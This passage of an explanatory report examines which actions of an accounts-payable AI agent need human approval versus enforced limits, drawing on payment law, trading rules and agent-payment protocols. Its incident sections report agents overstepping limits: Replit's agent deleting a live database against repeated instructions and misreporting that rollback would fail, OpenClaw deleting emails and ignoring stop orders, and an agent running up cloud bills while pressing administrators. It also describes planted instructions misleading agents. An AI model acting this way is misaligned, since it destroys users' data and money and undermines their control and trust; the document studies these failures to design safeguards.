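Merchants can start some payments, such as monthly subscriptions, without asking the customer. Berryman, who works in payment authentication, argues in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT* (2026) that this exemption won't cover an agent's purchase, because the customer triggers the payment by telling the agent to buy something. The exemption also requires a mandate from the customer to the merchant, but customers normally give their instructions to the agent. According to Berryman, the remaining route is a standing mandate to the merchant itself, which the customer must set up with strong authentication if they do so online with the payment provider involved.

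The other exemption covers mail and telephone orders. Berryman (2026) explains in *Chat and app orders are not MOTO* that an order typed into a web chat or an app won't qualify, because the customer has to place it offline. These are one practitioner's readings of a text that no court has yet applied, but they follow its wording closely. The European Banking Authority still has to write the detailed exemptions and may take account of whether the payer is a consumer, so they could end up broader for businesses than for consumers.

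Under the new rules, a person's approval of a payment won't be enough to protect the bank. Banks must also monitor transactions for fraud, and a bank that can't show its monitoring software ran would have to refund the payment, according to Berryman's *The monitoring you have to prove* (2026).

### Where regulators chose automatic limits

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a different approach to share trading in its 2010 market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule covers brokers that send their own or their customers' orders to exchanges. Some brokers had been letting customers trade through their connections without checking the orders first.

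The SEC now requires brokers to have controls that check orders automatically before they reach the market. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look wrong because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. A computer can send thousands of orders a second, too many for a person to read.

The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer's trading software can't loosen its own limits. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. In effect, a senior person gives yearly approval to the system that decides on each order.

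Knight Capital was the first company the SEC penalised under this rule. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software turned 212 customer orders into millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff could have stopped the trading, but Knight had no limit that would have stopped it automatically.

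The rule covers size, price and credit, which a computer can check from figures it already has. It doesn't cover whether a customer is wise to buy the shares. Payment law has started to require similar checks. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before sending a transfer in euros. This would often catch an invoice on which an attacker had replaced the supplier's account number. Businesses that send payments in batches can opt out of the check, and the PSR text keeps that option, but the accounts-payable company would do better to keep the check on.

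### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Overseers also need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't generally require them to approve each action.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint login at a bank.

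This is the only rule in the table above that requires two humans. It specifies "natural persons", so software can't fill either role. Even if they check separately, both people may make the same mistake, as the three Citibank staff who approved the Revlon payment did.

Paying invoices isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't apply to the accounts-payable agent. Under the original timetable, the duties for listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current text of the Act gives the date that applies to each listed system.

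### What users sign when an agent pays

When an agent clicks "pay", a bank can't assume that the user meant to pay, as it usually can when a person clicks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with support from card networks and payment companies, tries to solve this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user agreed to. A merchant or bank can check that nobody has altered a mandate.

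The original version of the protocol uses different mandates depending on whether the user is there to approve the purchase:

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user signs | A cart mandate | An intent mandate |
| When | After the agent has found the goods | Before the agent starts looking |
| What it settles | The items, merchant and price | The kind of purchase, conditions such as a maximum price, and an expiry date |
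| What the agent still decides | Nothing about the purchase | Which goods to buy, and when |

When the user is present, the merchant signs the cart first, which commits the merchant to supplying those goods at that price. The user then signs the same cart on their device. If the agent changes the price, the signatures no longer match. The user's signature approves one transaction and has much the same effect as the EU's link between approval, amount and payee.

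When the user is absent, the agent relies on the intent mandate. A merchant that isn't sure whether its goods match that mandate can ask the user to come back and confirm. The card network and the user's bank learn from a third record, the payment mandate, that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.

With an intent mandate, the user approves a class of purchases in advance, much as a company's managers give a general authorisation. Some of the mandate's terms can also work as boundaries. If the user allows up to $200 at one shop before Friday, the merchant or payment provider can reject anything else, whatever the agent has concluded. A term such as "comfortable running shoes" can't work this way, because someone or something has to judge whether the shoes are comfortable. The signature proves that the user agreed to those words, but not that the agent followed them.

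A further weakness of the intent mandate is that it includes the agent's restatement of the user's request, which the user signs. An agent that has misunderstood the request, or has read a planted instruction before drafting the mandate, could describe the purchase too broadly. The user would then have to notice the error before signing, as with any other approval screen.

An intent mandate also fits poorly with EU law. It may name neither the final amount nor the payee, so signing it can't supply an authentication code specific to both. Unless an exemption applies, the bank may have to ask an EU shopper to authenticate again once the agent has found something, or the shopper may have to give the merchant a standing mandate.

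OpenAI and the payment company Stripe rely more on limiting what the agent can spend in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025. The agent gives the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. These restrictions limit the damage if the token is stolen or misused. But a token shows how much the agent could spend, which may be more than the user wanted it to spend.

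Neither design settles who may commit a company's money. If the clerk signs a mandate for $48,000, it proves only that the clerk agreed.

### What regulators said in 2026

Banks often don't have the information these mandates contain. Speakers at a November 2026 conference discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, is working on a way for the companies that handle a card payment to share those details, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports.

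The missing information affects who pays. Under US consumer rules, a bank transfer generally isn't "unauthorised" if the customer gave their card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Those rules were written with relatives and employees in mind. If they extend to software, a shopper whose agent overspends may have no right to a refund, even if a signed mandate shows the spending limit.

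Britain's FCA plans a framework for what it calls agentic finance, covering agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability, and how agents carry out transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials elsewhere also raised compliance problems with AI agents in November.

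## Working out which approvals a payments agent needs

Existing rules mostly leave it to a company's managers to decide which payments a person must approve. To sort the accounts-payable agent's actions, managers can ask seven questions about each approval request:

1. Could a rule, applied by software outside the agent, have decided it?
2. Does the approver know something the system doesn't? A finance manager may know that the company has dropped a supplier. A clerk who sees only a script's name has nothing to add.
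3. Is the approver independent of the person who set the agent's task?
4. Are the requests rare enough for someone to read them?
5. Does something outside the agent enforce the pause, and does a "yes" cover only that exact action?
6. Can the company undo the action? If so, checking it afterwards may be enough.
7. Who answers for it if it goes wrong?

If a rule could replace an approval, the company can usually set a limit and let the agent act within it without asking. Otherwise, the company needs an approver with the right knowledge and authority, and it should take the most care over actions it can't undo.

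AWS's guidance bases approval on the risk of each action. Agents can read data without approval, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. This is a good way to decide how careful to be, but a company that followed it literally would need someone to approve every payment, even a $90 phone bill.

AWS also warns against letting a model that has read untrusted content decide which actions are risky, since a planted instruction could lead it to classify a payment as routine. It recommends fixed rules instead. A test in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* supports this advice even when no attacker is involved. Yan had a model sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, then simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped.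 So the bank's software should determine whether a payee is new, without relying on the agent's description.

### Eight actions, one by one

| Action | Limit or automatic check | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Read-only access to the invoice mailbox | Nobody |
| Run the matching script | A sandbox with copies of invoices, no network and no bank credential | Nobody |
| Install a package | The sandbox accepts only packages from the company's approved list | Nobody, but an administrator approves additions to the list |
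| Email a supplier | Known addresses only, and an automated reviewer checks the content | The clerk, if the reviewer refuses |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The agent can propose a change but can't make it | Two people |
| Pay a small recurring bill | Known supplier, expected amount, daily cap | Nobody each time, but the finance manager renews the rule every year |
| Pay a new supplier $48,000 | The bank holds the payment | Two people: the clerk submits it and the finance manager releases it |
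| Delete a ledger entry | The agent's login can't delete anything | One bookkeeper, for a correcting entry |

A change to a supplier's bank details needs as much protection as the $48,000 payment, because a false account number diverts every later payment to that supplier, including small bills that nobody looks at. One person should phone the supplier on a number the company already had, because a thief who sends new bank details can also send a new phone number. A colleague should then approve the change. For the same reason, the clerk shouldn't be able to add a new supplier alone.

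By contrast, an approver adds little when the action is a deletion. In Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let an assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, although nobody had asked it to. Bookkeepers can correct a mistake by adding an entry that reverses it, which preserves the history. The agent therefore never needs to delete records, and the company can remove its permission to do so instead of asking someone to approve each deletion.

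Emails are harder to classify, because the agent could accept a price rise or promise early payment even in a message to a known supplier. If the company can't get the reviewer to identify such commitments reliably, it could limit the agent to sending a few standard messages, such as a request for a missing order number, and have it leave any other email as a draft for the clerk.

### Requests, minutes and misses

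Suppose the agent takes 140 actions on a typical day. Under the old arrangement, the clerk approves every one. The table shows the number of decisions rather than actions, so a payment that two people must approve counts twice.

| Action | Times a day | Decisions before | Decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Running scripts | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Installing packages | 2 | 2 | 0 |
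| Emailing suppliers | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Changing bank details | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paying small recurring bills | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Making larger payments or paying new suppliers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Correcting the ledger | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 140 | 140 | 13 |

Cutting the number of decisions from 140 to 13 may not save any time. People in Yan's study spent about eight seconds on each request, and at that speed the clerk would get through 140 in 19 minutes. The 13 remaining decisions would take 26 minutes if the approver spent two minutes on each, opening the order and the delivery record. The company saves time only if the clerk would otherwise have read the requests. At 33 seconds each, the time volunteers needed with the best approval screen tested, 140 requests would take 77 minutes.

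Yan found something similar on a smaller scale. People who wrote their own rules answered fewer requests. But including the time spent writing the rules, they averaged 129 seconds, compared with 142 for people who approved everything, and the difference could easily be chance.

The benefit is that fewer dangerous actions get through. Suppose 20 of the 35,000 actions the agent takes over 250 working days are dangerous. A busy clerk catches 15% of these, close to the rate for Anthropic's testers. Suppose that under the new arrangement the boundaries stop 90% of the dangerous technical actions, the automated reviewer catches 80% of the bad emails, and each of the two approvers catches 60% of the bad payments and changes of bank details.

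| Kind of action | Dangerous ones in a year | Get through before | Get through after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts, packages and deletions | 12 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Emails | 4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Larger payments and bank details | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Total | 20 | 17.0 | 2.6 to 3.6 |

The payments row has a range because the second approver may or may not miss the same bad requests as the first. The share of bad requests that get through is 16% if the two approvers' mistakes are unrelated and 40% if they make the same mistakes.

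These inputs are mostly guesses, so the totals are useful only for comparing the two arrangements. The comparison doesn't depend on the clerk being careless. A clerk who reviewed 140 requests a day and caught 60% of all dangerous actions would still let eight through. The table also leaves out false bills small enough to fit the rule for recurring payments. Nobody reviews those, so the company has to limit how much they can cost.

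### When the cap matters more than the approver

The bank already refuses any single payment over $50,000. Suppose the company usually pays about $80,000 a day and adds a daily cap of $100,000, of which at most $20,000 can go to bills that nobody approves. It can then lose at most $100,000 in a day, or $20,000 if the people approving bills make no mistakes.

Those limits are daily, so the total loss also depends on how soon someone notices. If a bookkeeper compares the bank statement with the ledger every morning, the loss should stop after one day. If the bookkeeper does this only once a week, the company could lose $500,000 over five working days, including $100,000 in payments that nobody approved.

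To compare the daily cap with the approver, suppose a thief submits ten false invoices in one day, each for $48,000, and there are no other payments. The finance manager judges each invoice separately.

| Manager's catch rate | Average loss with the manager alone | Average loss with the manager and the daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $480,000 | $96,000 |
| 15% | $408,000 | $96,000 |
| 60% | $192,000 | About $93,000 |
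| 90% | $48,000 | About $44,000 |
| 99% | $4,800 | About $4,800 |

The cap lets through two of the ten payments, a fifth of the money. A manager without a cap would have to catch more than 80% of the false invoices to do better than the cap alone. None of the groups in the 2026 experiments on approval requests did that well.

In practice, a manager who believes the first false invoice will probably believe the next nine too, because they look alike. With a 60% catch rate, that could mean a 40% chance of losing the whole $480,000. The average loss is the same as if the manager judged each invoice separately, but the worst case is much more likely, and only the cap prevents it.

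The cap would not stop a single false invoice for $48,000, because the payment is below both limits. The manager is the only protection against it, and raising the manager's catch rate from 60% to 90% cuts the average loss from $19,200 to $4,800. Lowering the cap enough to stop that payment would also stop legitimate ones. The company therefore needs the manager to catch individual bad payments, as well as the cap to limit losses from a run of them.

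### Instructions that didn't hold

In the first two incidents, agents ignored instructions to leave things alone. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a business that serves software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted his app's live database. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data while it was still building the app. The company had told it to stop changing code, eleven times in capital letters, but it carried on.

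This case needed a boundary, because an agent working on a new version of an app can use test data. A rule could have kept it away from the live database without anyone reading a request. An enforced approval might also have saved the data, since Lemkin had plainly forbidden changes. But SaaStr admits it never imagined the app would use one database for both test and live data, so someone could have approved a deletion thinking it affected only test data.

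The incident also shows why a company shouldn't ask the agent whether an action is reversible. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but in a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The accounts-payable company should test in advance whether a rollback would work, by restoring a copy of its ledger from a backup.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post reproduced by NDTV. Replit began separating development databases from live ones that weekend. Developers then had to move database changes into the live version themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. A person therefore has one decision to make, when a change is about to affect customers.

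Some users disliked the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one person calls it "a little annoying" and asks how to go back. Another suggests connecting the live app to the development database, which would recreate the arrangement that led to Lemkin's data loss. This kind of separation lasts only if the people it inconveniences can't remove it on their own.

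Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had a similar problem with her email, according to a post quoted by Willison. She asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to save space, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting messages and kept going even though she told it to stop several times over the next few minutes.

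Yue had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Better wording was therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

An approver was the right choice here, because no rule could have determined which emails Yue still wanted. But nothing enforced the pause. If the agent had started with read-only access, it could only have produced its list. Yue could then have approved the list, and a separate program could have deleted only those messages. Her test on the small inbox couldn't have revealed the problem, since compaction happened only with the large one, but read-only access would have worked the same way on both.

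### A "yes" with no amount attached

In May 2026, an agent ran up a $6,531 bill with Amazon's cloud service after its operator had told it to go ahead. The operator wanted an index of DN42, a network where volunteers practise running internet equipment. Lan Tian (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the agent first asked the network's administrators to register it, because it couldn't write code in their repository without its operator's permission, and they told it to ask its operator.

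Lebedel's *Why Human-in-the-Loop Fails as an AI Agent Guardrail* describes an agent that proposed to scan DN42 from five large servers. The operator replied, "continue immediately without delay". The agent then ran its set-up templates repeatedly, which created duplicate servers and other services. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

It isn't clear what the operator approved, so Lebedel may be too hard on the operator in treating this as a case where every check worked and the approver failed. In Lebedel's version, the agent had already published its plan for the servers. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) puts the approval earlier, before the agent proposed any servers. If so, the operator may have agreed only to let the agent join the network. In either version, the reply named no amount and wasn't tied to a particular set of servers, so it would have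 covered a bill of any size.

In a message sent after shutting the agent down, the operator blamed "the cost too high and much charges on card" and said the next agent would get only a "restricted aws key" and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. The restricted key is a good idea. The speed limit would protect DN42's volunteers, but it wouldn't do much to reduce the operator's bill, because an idle server still costs money.

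The agent in this incident should have had a boundary, such as a key that couldn't start large servers and a hard limit on spending. The blog post that quotes the operator also recommends a spending limit, but it adds human approval of every spending decision, which would probably produce more replies like the first one. Lebedel gives better advice, which is to "assume every approval will eventually be rubber-stamped" and then work out how much damage would follow. Lebedel's company, StackOne, benefits from this conclusion because it sells a service that holds agents' credentials, but the arithmetic for the ten false invoices supports it too.

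DN42's administrators also had to approve the agent's registration before it could join. The agent had to wait, but it could still spend money. It reminded the administrators that its servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". An approval protects only against the action it delays, so a company should check what the agent can spend while it waits.

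### Where the questions give no clear answer

Amazon's own incident is difficult to classify because the published accounts conflict. In December 2025, an outage in one region of mainland China affected a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers had reportedly let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the system, causing an interruption of about 13 hours. Amazon calls the interruption brief, attributes it to "user error" in the form of a role with the wrong access settings, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

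If Amazon is right, the system needed a boundary. Yet the only new safeguard it names is mandatory peer review for production access, which is a form of human approval. This makes sense if a colleague reviews who gets access to live systems, but it would be less useful if someone had to approve each routine session. Amazon doesn't specify which it means.

It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. In TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, an Amazon spokesperson says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it may take. So either an engineer approved the deletion, which would be a failure of approval, or someone had changed the settings, which would be a failure to protect a boundary. These failures call for different remedies. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't involve the agent.

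Responsibility is no easier to assign. "User error" could refer to the engineer who ran Kiro, but the person who set up the role might be more to blame. The accounts-payable company should decide in advance who is responsible for what. For example, the finance manager could answer for each payment released, and an administrator for the limits on the agent's access.

The answers to these questions can also conflict. The clerk usually knows the most about an invoice from dealing with the supplier, but isn't independent, having also set the agent's task. The finance manager is independent but may never have heard of the supplier. Having both approve a $48,000 payment solves this. In a business with one owner and no other office staff, nobody independent is available, and the owner's best option may be a low cap and an outside bookkeeper who checks the bank statement each month.

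For a recurring bill, such as a $400 monthly software subscription, a rule can confirm that the supplier and amount are right, but it will keep doing so for years after the last employee stops using the software. Because each payment is correct, none is a good occasion to ask someone for approval. The finance manager would catch the waste when renewing the rule each year, but by then the company could have lost up to $4,800. A quarterly review would limit the loss to $1,200 but add three meetings a year about bills that are mostly fine.
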